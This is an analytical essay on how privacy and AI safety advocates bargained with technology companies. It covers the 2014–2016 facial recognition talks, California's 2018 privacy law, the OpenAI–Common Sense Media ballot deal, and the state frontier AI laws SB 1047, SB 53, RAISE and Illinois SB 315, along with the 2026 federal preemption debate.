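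The talks lasted sixteen months. In June 2015 the privacy groups asked whether a company should need consent before identifying by name a person walking down a public street who had never heard of it. This was the easiest case they could think of, but according to the groups, no company or trade association in the talks would agree that consent should be required. Nine organisations and scholars withdrew together, including the ACLU, EFF, CDT and Common Sense Media.

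The groups gave up little by leaving, since any code would have been voluntary. They also had an alternative in Illinois, where a 2008 law already required companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's face and let individuals sue. Users had sued Facebook under that law weeks before the walkout, and the company later paid $650 million to settle. A national code that treated consent as optional could have been used to argue for weakening the law, and the groups' endorsement would have strengthened that argument.

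In June 2016, the remaining participants published recommendations that encouraged companies to disclose what they were doing but did not require consent. Without the main privacy groups, the document could hardly be called a compromise. This supports Holdo and Bengtsson's point that a partner's approval is worth something only if the partner can refuse.

The walkout did not end relations between the two sides. CDT stayed in the agency's parallel talks on drones and supported the recommendations that came out of them in May 2016. Because the groups left over one stated principle rather than general mistrust, the companies could see what had caused the break and what would not cause another.

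### The 2018 privacy law

Alastair Mactaggart knew almost nobody in technology policy when he began his campaign. He had become interested in data collection after talking to a Google engineer at a dinner party. He wrote his ballot measure with a small group that included Rick Arney, a finance executive, and Mary Stone Ross, a former lawyer for the House Intelligence Committee. He spent more than $3 million of his own money. The campaign needed about 366,000 signatures and submitted about 629,000.

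Google, AT&T and other companies had begun to fund a campaign against the measure. Facebook also gave money, but stopped opposing the measure in April 2018, during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Both sides still had to weigh a long and expensive fight against accepting a weaker law, which Mactaggart could have at once and which the companies could hope the legislature would soften in later years.

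Two legislators, Senator Robert Hertzberg and Assembly member Ed Chau, brokered most of the negotiations. They put the new text into Chau's privacy bill, which had stalled the year before, and the text went from publication to signature in about a week. Both houses passed the bill with no votes against. Common Sense Media supported it. Other privacy groups disliked the speed and the loss of the right to sue, and Ross opposed the trade and parted ways with Mactaggart over it.

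A majority of legislators could now amend the law, and in 2019 companies and trade associations backed a series of bills to narrow it before it took effect. Privacy groups and their allies in the legislature defeated most of the broader ones. Mactaggart then sought to protect the law with the 2020 measure, which 56 per cent of voters approved. It set up a dedicated privacy agency and allowed later amendments only if they further the measure's purpose.

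That second measure divided reformers as well. The ACLU of Northern California opposed it, partly because it let businesses charge more to customers who refuse to share data, and EFF took no side. Mactaggart later joined the new agency's board. In November 2024 he cast the only vote against advancing a broad draft of rules on automated decisions, because he thought they went too far. He may never have wanted what the other privacy groups wanted, as his willingness to give up the right to sue in 2018 already suggested. That is at least as likely as a drift towards industry, which his critics could see in the vote.

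### OpenAI and Common Sense Media

Like Mactaggart, Common Sense Media took its dispute with technology companies to the ballot, but only after a bill had failed. In 2025 it co-sponsored a California bill to keep children away from chatbots that might harm them. Lobbyists for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and for other technology companies opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, Common Sense Media blamed the large technology companies and promised to come back stronger in 2026.

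OpenAI and Common Sense had already produced AI guidelines and educational materials together, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*. Common Sense still criticised the company. *OpenAI backs child safety group's AI ballot fight*, a news aggregator's account of the deal, describes a November 2025 review in which Common Sense judged ChatGPT and its main rivals unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health.

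#### A ballot threat and a counter-threat

Soon after the veto, Common Sense filed a ballot measure that would have barred minors from chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk, banned smartphones in schools and let families sue. In December OpenAI filed its own measure, which CalMatters describes as largely a copy of existing law. That law requires companion chatbots to follow a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind people every three hours that they are talking to an AI. Under the terms of each measure, the one with more votes would prevail if both passed.

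The rival measure weakened Common Sense's position before anyone had voted. Suppose the group valued its own measure at 100, the campaign would cost it 10, and it had a 60 per cent chance of winning alone. Going ahead alone would then be worth 50. If a well-funded rival confused voters enough to cut that chance to 35 per cent, going ahead alone would be worth only 25. A merged measure worth 40 would be a bad deal in the first case and a good one in the second. A company can therefore make a mediocre offer worth accepting by damaging the alternative, and an advocate who accepts it may be bargaining sensibly. Uber, Lyft and other gig-work firms had shown how much companies could spend on a California ballot measure in 2020, when they put 200 million dollars into a successful one on their drivers' employment status.

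OpenAI had its own reasons to settle. Several families had sued it over suicides and mental breakdowns that they linked to ChatGPT. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told reporters that Common Sense had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that building such trust was important to the company's "societal license". According to the aggregator, the two organisations had been in contact for more than a year when Lehane met James Steyer, the founder of Common Sense, in December and proposed a compromise.

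#### What the merged measure left out

On 9 January 2026 they announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text and called the measure the most comprehensive youth AI safety effort in the country. Chatbot companies would have to estimate users' ages, give parents controls, assess risks to children every year and submit to independent audits. They could not target advertising at children, or let chatbots simulate romance with them or foster emotional dependence.

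The deal dropped the ban on phones in schools and the ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk, although the measure still required safeguards against such content. It also removed families' right to sue, leaving the state attorney general to enforce the law through financial penalties. Mactaggart had made much the same concession in 2018.

OpenAI pledged 10 million dollars to promote the measure, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, which attributes the figure to the *Wall Street Journal*. The money was for the campaign, and none of these accounts describes it as a grant to Common Sense. But it gave OpenAI more control over the threat of a ballot vote. Mactaggart could have gone to the voters in 2018 whatever the companies did, because he was paying for the campaign himself. Common Sense had dropped its own measure for one that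 OpenAI, its opponent, was financing, so it could not easily go ahead if OpenAI lost interest.

#### The critics

Other reform groups objected almost at once. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED) and Tech Oversight California, which had both sponsored AI laws, sent legislators a letter against the measure. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, they warned that the measure would exempt AI companies from existing consumer protections and that it defined "severe harms" too narrowly to cover emotional distress. John Bennett, the director of CITED, also complained that Steyer had negotiated alone, without the child and consumer advocates who had lobbied beside him the year before.

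Bennett also thought the tactics were odd. Campaigners usually file a very strong measure and then bargain it down in the legislature, whereas Common Sense had made its concessions first. If voters approved the measure, later changes would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which would make it hard to respond to new dangers. Bennett feared that limits on amendment, which Mactaggart had used in 2020 to protect a law from companies, would now keep reformers from strengthening a weak one.

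Senator Steve Padilla, who had written the state's existing chatbot law, welcomed the agreement but wanted the legislature to handle the matter in public. He objected to putting the rules in the state constitution, though reports differ on whether the measure would have done that. CalMatters described a constitutional amendment needing 874,641 signatures, while Ballotpedia's *California Regulate Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Minors Initiative (2026)* lists an ordinary statute needing 546,651.

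Common Sense replied that the measure would be the country's strongest youth AI safety law, whether voters or legislators passed it, but did not answer the letter point by point. Steyer had presented the deal as strategy, saying he would use any political tool that got most of what he wanted. Axios reported that he had also said the legislature would ideally pass something similar quickly and save everyone the expense of a ballot campaign.

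#### From the ballot to the legislature

The campaign stopped within five weeks. On 12 February the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) and Encode AI, which had worked on SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, welcomed what they called OpenAI's decision not to go ahead with the initiative. An analysis by the state's Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee attributes the decision to both of the initiative's partners. In March a coalition that included EPIC still asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure fully, writing that a company with its record "does not get to write the rules" (EPIC, 2026).

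A second dispute followed over money. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition had been asking nonprofits to support its policies for children and chatbots. Several of them learned only later, from the *San Francisco Standard*, that OpenAI was funding the coalition. One nonprofit leader told the newspaper that the discovery left "a very grimy feeling", as Gizmodo reported. Unlike the AT&T Foundation's grantees, who knew who was funding them and kept it from regulators, these nonprofits did not know about OpenAI's money and so could not have weighed the risk to their reputations. OpenAI had said in January that it wanted the trust that came with Common Sense's name, and hiding its funding put that trust at risk.

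Meanwhile, Padilla and Assembly members Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks had taken up the initiative's framework in two bills. Padilla's bill, SB 1119, became known as Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT had allegedly coached him. CITED, which had opposed the ballot measure, supported the bill. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) describes intense negotiations involving OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic. Anthropic, which doesn't allow users under 18, negotiated its way out of the bill's requirements. *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom* (Novak, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tried to speak to Newsom about the bill in the week before it passed.

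The Senate passed the bill by 39 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 64 to 4, and Newsom signed it on 10 September. Like the January measure, it includes age checks, parental controls and independent audits. It also restores part of what Common Sense had given up. According to Senator Steve Padilla's office, families have a right to seek redress when companies break the rules on crisis referrals, parental notice, default protections or harmful outputs. The ballot measure never reached the voters.

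OpenAI supported the final bill. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, presented it as building on the company's work on the January measure. That gives some support to Steyer's strategy, because a company that had publicly endorsed age checks and audits in January could not easily oppose them in August. The critics can reply that the right to sue came back only because they and the legislators rejected the January terms. Both may be right, since more demanding groups outside a deal can improve on it after moderates have set a minimum, provided the deal has not already locked in its terms. If voters had approved the measure in November, the two-thirds rule might have prevented that improvement.

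Common Sense Media seems to have kept its freedom to oppose technology companies. On the day Newsom signed Adam's Law, it also celebrated a law that bars social media platforms from offering addictive features to users under 16. The January bargain is harder to judge. It was clearly worse on lawsuits than what the legislature passed eight months later, but in January the group had already seen a bill vetoed, faced a well-funded rival, and could not have counted on Adam's Law. The bargain probably hurt the group's relations with other reformers more than its independence from OpenAI.

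### What the reformers could do instead

In four of the five disputes, all but Mactaggart's, the main negotiators had either worked together before or spent more than a year in regular contact by the time the talks ended. The reformers' options without a deal varied much more.

| Dispute | Contact between the sides | What reformers could do without a deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALEA, 1994 | Negotiators had worked on earlier laws together | Have two allied chairmen block the bill, and face it again the next year | A narrower wiretapping law, which the FCC later widened |
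| Do Not Track, 2011–2019 | Years of weekly calls | Wait for a law that Congress was not passing | A standard that few companies followed |
| Facial recognition, 2014–2016 | Sixteen months of talks, often between old acquaintances | Leave, and rely on the Illinois law | A weak voluntary code without the groups' approval |
| Privacy law, 2018 | Mactaggart was a newcomer | Put a measure that he was funding to the voters | A binding law, which voters strengthened in 2020 |
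| Children and chatbots, 2026 | A joint project and over a year of contact | Gather signatures for a measure facing a funded rival | An abandoned joint measure, then a stronger law |

Reformers got binding rules when they could threaten the other side with consequences, and voluntary terms that companies could ignore when they could not. The threat had to be ready to use, and it helped if the reformers controlled it themselves. Berman's side depended on two chairmen, one of whom was leaving. The Do Not Track advocates depended on a Congress that never acted. After January 2026, Common Sense depended partly on OpenAI's money, and the pressure that improved its terms came from legislators and other groups.

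Personal ties still affected some of the details. Berman's standing with Leahy and Edwards probably gave EFF influence over the text that a stranger would not have had. Contact between OpenAI and Common Sense may have made it easier for Lehane to propose a truce. But long acquaintance did not persuade the advertisers to accept limits on tracking, and Mactaggart got his law without such ties.

Five cases are weak evidence about which of these factors is decisive. If two of the five had strong threats and two had good outcomes, with no connection between them, the two with strong threats would still be the two with good outcomes one time in ten. The real risk of being misled is higher, because anyone who grades the threats already knows how the talks ended, and a threat looks credible once it has worked. The cases also overlap, since EFF and CDT took part in the first three and Common Sense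 in the last three. Both ballot campaigns happened in California, where a Democratic legislature was already inclined to regulate technology companies.

The table omits threats that failed. In 2012 a California measure to label genetically modified food led in the polls two months before the vote, but lost after food and seed companies spent more than 40 million dollars against it. A reformer who had compromised that summer would have looked weak until the measure lost in November. The table also omits bargains that never became news. Two advocates who know each other well can agree on a definition in an afternoon, so that a committee doesn't need to hold a hearing, and neither has any reason to tell a reporter. If personal ties help most in such cases, a comparison of famous disputes will underestimate their value.

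## How have AI companies and safety groups bargained over state laws?

Bargaining over frontier AI laws has been closer to a repeated game than any of those five disputes, because many of the same companies, nonprofits and legislators negotiated one state bill after another between 2024 and 2026. All the bills dealt with the risk that the most capable models might help cause a catastrophe, such as a biological attack. Each bill went through successive drafts, so an outsider can compare what the reformers first asked for with what they got.

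### The players and their ties

California's 2025 law covers five Bay Area developers, according to the San Francisco Public Press: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI. Trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association lobby on the industry's side, as does Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups.

The reform side is smaller. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and Economic Security California Action sponsored California's 2024 bill, meaning they promoted it and worked on it with the senator who introduced it. Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored the 2025 bill, with a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Nathan Calvin worked on the first bill for the Action Fund and on the second for Encode.

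Several people have moved between the two sides. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should carry out its law, lists where its contributors now work. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the expert group that advised Governor Gavin Newsom on frontier AI, has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of the 2024 bill, is at OpenAI. Two others are now at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, and one works at the state office that receives the companies' incident reports.

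Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given several million dollars to the Center for AI Safety, the Action Fund's sister organisation. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, joined the company in 2025. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round and co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict AI rules.

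AI companies and their staff also spend money on politics. In February 2026 Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, fund Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that opposes most state AI regulation. *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, a May 2026 issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, called campaign donations from Anthropic and OpenAI employees a possible "secret weapon" for AI safety in that year's elections. The San Francisco Public Press wrote that AI firms directly fund some safety organisations, without naming any.

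Anthropic and the Future of Life Institute share a funder, but Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law while the institute's Alexandra Tsalidis criticised it. She objected that companies need not report the theft of a model unless somebody gets hurt.

### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. He said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state AI laws that was hurting startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that harming startups would make no sense because many were its customers, and that the California law it had supported exempted smaller companies.

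Amodei's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which few startups approach. Google, Meta and OpenAI all resisted the 2024 bill, although they too would have had reason to welcome a law that protected large companies from small rivals.

A narrower version of the charge is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic already published a safety policy and reports on its models. A law requiring every company to do the same would cost it less than it would cost a competitor that did not. Anthropic (2025) made a similar point in endorsing the law, writing that without it companies might have growing incentives to cut back on safety and disclosure to compete. Wansley would call this virtuous capture, and it serves reformers only while the company's interests match theirs.

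Many critics in the safety movement believe those interests diverged in 2024. They accuse Anthropic of using its good reputation among reformers to weaken the bill, which is almost the opposite of what Sacks alleged.

### SB 1047 and a conditional promise

State Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the original version, which required developers to test their most powerful models and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would review annual certifications from developers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. By the summer the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, and the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee reported that it would require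 outside audits before a developer used or released one. Companies that rent out computing power would also have to check their customers' identities.

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a "support if amended" letter, a standard form in Sacramento for saying what would win an organisation over. Its main objection was to what it called pre-harm enforcement, since the state could sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan when nobody had suffered any harm. Anthropic proposed a different arrangement:

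- Developers would have to write and publish a safety plan, but the state would not prescribe its contents.
- Before any harm occurred, the state could act mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow a plan, or lied about it.
- After a catastrophe, a developer would share liability if defects in its plan had materially contributed.

Anthropic asked for fifteen changes to the bill, including dropping the new agency, removing the checks on cloud customers, and allowing 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident. It promised to support the bill if legislators made all of the changes, but said it "may or may not" do so if they made only some.

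The company's promise was weak, since Wiener could grant fourteen of the requests and still have no claim on its support. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, by Nathan Calvin, shows that he granted many of them. The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division, though some of its duties moved to an existing department. They limited fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat, removed a rule on uniform pricing, and made the quality of a developer's safety plan relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. They left the cloud checks and the 72-hour deadline unchanged, and moved away from the company's position on audits by giving the state the power to issue binding rules for auditors.

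Six days later Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and Anthropic's own version, and that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He did not ask Newsom to sign it. Anthropic had not broken a promise, because it had offered its support only for the full list of changes, but the sponsors had already made their concessions and got a lukewarm letter in return.

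### Did the amendments make the bill passable?

Google and Meta had written to Wiener with concerns, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to regulate AI instead, ThePrint reported. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder innovation and investment. The legislature passed it anyway, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

Anthropic's defenders say that the original bill had no chance of becoming law and that the changes gave a weaker version some chance. Anthropic's critics say that the company got most of what it asked for and never formally endorsed the result. The consumer group Consumer Watchdog listed the bill among those that had been partly weakened in *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*.

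Whether the disputed amendments were worth making depends on how much they raised the bill's chance of being signed. Suppose they cut the bill's value to its sponsors from 100 to 70. If the original had a 20 per cent chance, the amended version would have needed at least a 29 per cent chance to be worth the change.

Newsom's stated reasons for the veto give little sign of such a gain. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. None of Anthropic's fifteen requests would have met either objection, and Anthropic had even considered the focus on large developers a strength of the bill. The amendments therefore addressed Anthropic's concerns, although the sponsors needed Newsom's approval more.

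Newsom's stated reasons for the veto may not have been his real ones. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that had registered opposition, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had also opposed the bill. If their pressure caused the veto, a clear endorsement from a leading developer might have offset some of it. But Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had publicly backed the bill, and Newsom still vetoed it. The changes Anthropic won seem to have weakened the bill, and nobody has shown that they improved its chances much.

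### SB 53: what California traded away

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise him, including Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed the bill. According to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, their June 2025 report mostly endorsed the kinds of policy that Newsom had vetoed, but contained no serious discussion of legal liability.

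Wiener built his next bill, SB 53, on the report. He gave up liability at the start. One of his messages announcing the new text, quoted in MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, ended with "No liability." He also wrote to AI companies asking for suggestions. In July the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added annual outside audits to the bill, starting in 2030 so that enough auditors would exist by then.

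The bill lost its audit requirement at the end of August in the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which decides in private which bills go to a vote and was considering some 260 others. More cuts followed on 5 September. A later analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee attributes the changes to a wish "to address opposition concerns". The revenue threshold for the strictest duties rose from 100 million to 500 million dollars. The maximum fine fell from 10 million to 1 million dollars, which is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just above the new threshold. Contractors lost whistleblower protection, and the attorney general lost the power to update the definition of a covered developer. The July version had required companies to publish their risk assessments of models they used internally, but they could now send the state confidential summaries instead.

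Nobody has established who asked for which change. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to answer follow-up questions. The legislature released letters sent to committees but no direct communications with his staff. His spokesman said the amendments came out of discussions with the governor's office, companies, advocacy groups and academics. He also said that Anthropic had provided technical assistance and that Wiener had held talks with TechNet.

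The final text of SB 53 resembles what Anthropic, one of the companies the law regulates, had proposed a year earlier. Developers write and publish their own safety frameworks, the state penalises false statements and failures to follow the frameworks, companies have 15 days to report most incidents, and only employees can be protected whistleblowers. But Anthropic had called shared liability after a catastrophe the core of its proposal. SB 53 has no such provision, so on liability it is weaker than the law Anthropic had offered to support.

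Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September, three days after the last major amendments. KQED reported that it was the first large AI company to do so, and Wiener called the company a "courageous and steadfast champion" for safety. Anthropic also wanted the bill to require developers to disclose more about their tests and to let regulators update the rules, a power the legislature had just removed. This is some evidence that Anthropic did not push for that removal, although it could have done so privately.

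Both houses had passed the bill by 13 September, and Newsom signed it on the 29th. According to Lima-Strong, Meta called the law a positive step and OpenAI said it was pleased, although trade groups whose members include some of the large developers had urged a veto. A company can in this way keep good relations with legislators while its trade association opposes a bill, and reformers who judge the company only by its own statements will overestimate its goodwill.

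### Was SB 53 a compromise?

The deal needed less trust than the one in 2024 because the sponsors had the final text and Anthropic's endorsement within days of each other, and the vote came in the same week. It is harder to judge whether the sponsors could have kept more of the bill. Newsom had vetoed the last one, and James Steyer of Common Sense Media thought Newsom needed the technology industry's money. But Newsom's own experts had recommended outside assessment, and the audits would not have begun for more than four years.

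Ball put the chance of a signature at about 75 per cent after the audits were dropped from the bill. If keeping them would have lowered the chance to 60 per cent, dropping them made sense as long as they accounted for less than a fifth of the bill's value. Someone who thinks self-written safety plans are worth little without an outside check will put the audits' share much higher.

Some early supporters felt let down. The Signals Network, which represents whistleblowers, called the narrower protections concerning. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said the law would be nowhere near good enough if it were the only AI safety law California ever passed. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the sponsors, defended the narrowing, saying his group took seriously the companies' fears about trade secrets and about employees who might use the protections unfairly.

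Critics could take that answer as a sign of cultural capture, since a reform advocate was explaining the industry's worries on its behalf. But negotiators also need to understand an opponent's worries to find terms it will accept, and one interview isn't enough to distinguish the two. Encode's public fight with OpenAI, which was under way within two weeks of the signing, is better evidence of whether it had been captured.

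### OpenAI's subpoenas

The fight was about subpoenas (legal demands for documents) that OpenAI had sent that summer, while SB 53 was before the legislature, to several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and a watchdog called the Midas Project. OpenAI sent them as part of its defence against a lawsuit by Musk, one of its co-founders, who wanted to stop it from turning into a more conventional company. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* relayed a report that OpenAI saw its opponents as part of a "billionaire conspiracy" against its mission and had accused the Midas Project of taking Musk's money. Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, said the company seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff simply cared about the issue.

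In October Calvin wrote that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena, and that OpenAI had demanded Encode's communications about SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode's brief supporting Musk's side in the lawsuit raised fair questions about who was funding Encode and whether the critics were coordinating. He added that subpoenas were a normal part of litigation and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode and the Midas Project both denied taking money from Musk.

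Kwon's explanation is partly reasonable, since a group that enters a lawsuit can expect the other side to ask about its backers. But a list of donors would have shown whether Musk was funding Encode, so the demand for messages about a pending bill is much harder to justify. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that it did not seem great.

OpenAI had no agreement with Encode, but it broke an unwritten rule of legislative bargaining, that opponents do not use the courts to read each other's lobbying correspondence. When the water association sued the Environmental Protection Agency, both sides understood why. Encode, however, could not tell whether OpenAI's lawyers had simply asked for too much or the company meant to intimidate it. Calvin made the dispute public, so every other reform group could hear of it.

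### New York starts from California's text

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, in June 2025. The bill originally required developers to hire outside auditors, but the sponsors dropped that requirement before the vote, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The June version kept large fines and barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

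Governor Kathy Hochul had until 20 December to sign or veto New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI and the super PAC Leading the Future lobbied her to bring the bill into line with California's law, according to the San Francisco Public Press. In November, the super PAC had announced that it would spend money against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, in his run for Congress. In December, Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with California's SB 53, nearly word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). City & State (2025) describes a stalemate in which she treated this as her best offer.

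The sponsors then won some of their bill back. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. The department can also consider additional reporting requirements, a kind of power that California had taken away from its attorney general. The sponsors got little on fines. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that fines fell from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million. The San Francisco Public Press credited the sponsors with preserving the bill's stronger accountability and liability provisions, which seems generous given the tenfold cut in fines.

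| Bill | Liability and fines | Outside audits | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, mid-2024 | State can sue before any harm | Required before release | Within 72 hours |
| SB 1047, as vetoed | Fines only for harm or imminent threat; a poor safety plan counts against the developer | Required, with binding rules for auditors | Within 72 hours |
| SB 53, summer 2025 | No liability for harm; fines up to $10 million | Yearly from 2030 | Within 15 days, including any theft of a model |
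| SB 53, as signed | No liability for harm; fines up to $1 million | None | Within 15 days; theft counts only if it causes death or injury |
| RAISE, before the governor's changes | No release of models posing unreasonable risk; fines up to $10 million, then $30 million | In the first text, gone by June | Within 72 hours |
| RAISE, as agreed | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | None | Within 72 hours |

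Both sides welcomed the outcome. The sponsors called the protections "nation-leading" in their announcement, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025). Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, was pleased that the Act largely matched California's law.

New York also showed that a concession in one state can weaken a group's position in another, which the group may not foresee when it makes the concession. Transformer's *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* quotes an anonymous source who said that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and would now become the ceiling. When the California sponsors accepted lower fines, they were comparing a weaker law with another veto, and had less reason to consider the effect on New York. If a clause is worth 10 in California, and giving it up there raises the chance of losing it in an equally important state by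 50 percentage points, the expected loss is 15. A company that operates in every state will usually consider the effect on other states, but a state-level campaigner may not.

### Illinois in 2026

Precedent then helped the reformers in Illinois. In May 2026 the Illinois House unanimously passed SB 315, which combines the transparency rules of the California and New York laws with the outside audits that both states had dropped. Auditors would check whether developers follow their own safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker said he would sign it. By November the Carnegie report listed Illinois and New York as states whose frameworks SB 53 had inspired.

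Industry groups responded differently to SB 315. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, opposed it. Build American AI, an arm of Leading the Future, expressed support for the bill only after it had passed. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, which had supported all three laws, told Transformer that stronger state laws gave safety advocates more bargaining power in Washington, where members of Congress were discussing preemption.

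OpenAI backed a second Illinois bill, SB 3444, and Anthropic opposed it. The bill proposed to protect developers from liability for catastrophic harm that they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided that they had published their safety reports. In 2024 Anthropic had wanted courts to be able to use a published safety plan as evidence against a careless developer, whereas under SB 3444 publishing one would help to shield the developer. Reform advocates and companies can therefore agree on disclosure and still disagree about its legal purpose.

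OpenAI's support for both Illinois bills also shows why a company's endorsement of a bill is poor evidence that it has come to share reformers' goals. OpenAI accepted audits of its safety policies while seeking protection from lawsuits that might follow if those policies failed. Both positions make sense for a firm that prefers predictable legal duties to the uncertainty of jury trials.

### Trust or pressure

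Trust does not seem to have driven these bargains, because the terms did not improve most where the same people had dealt with each other longest. Wiener, Encode and Anthropic were involved in both rounds in California, but the state's second bill was much weaker than its first. The strongest text to win the companies' support came from Illinois.

OpenAI's record is the hardest to explain by trust. In August 2025 Lehane asked Newsom on its behalf to treat developers as complying with state rules if they signed up to a European code or a federal safety agreement. That same summer the company sent its subpoenas. Nine months later it endorsed a state law that included audits, which California had dropped from its own. Nothing reform groups have described suggests that relations had become friendly in between.

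Companies were under more pressure, though, because two large states had passed laws and Congress had not. A company facing a series of state bills had good reason to help shape the next one. A developer that already had to publish a safety framework in California and New York also gave up less by letting someone check it. Transformer took the endorsements as a sign that the companies did not expect compliance to be onerous. The Illinois result was therefore partly a product of the weak laws before it, which is the best argument for the sponsors who accepted those laws.

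Anthropic is a more plausible example of trust. It gave Wiener's staff technical help, endorsed his bill once the text was settled, and supported the next step in Illinois. But each bill it endorsed was close to the design it had proposed in July 2024, so it would probably have supported them whoever had asked. The 2024 letter may have been more useful to the sponsors than a good relationship with the company, because its fifteen points showed which clauses a leading developer would fight over.

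No public record from any of the three states shows a reform group giving up a clause in return for a company's private promise. In each bargain, the companies offered a public endorsement or silence, which the sponsors could check before the vote. The messages that Wiener's office did not release may contain private promises.

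## What did the 2026 negotiations in Congress do to trust?

State legislators who bargained with AI companies could usually see a company's endorsement before the vote, but in Congress in 2026, companies and reform groups commented separately on unpublished drafts. The main dispute was over federal preemption, which would have undone much of what reformers had won in California, New York and Illinois. In October *Politico* obtained one of the drafts, written by Anthropic, and the reaction damaged what was probably reform advocates' best relationship with a large AI company.

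### The House draft

On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks showing how they manage catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. In exchange, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, though states could still regulate how people used one. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan's office described three states' frontier AI laws as "federalized", a term the draft did not distinguish from preemption.

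Earlier that week, before the text was released, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, began running advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk, but said that a national standard should protect people at least as much as it preempts.

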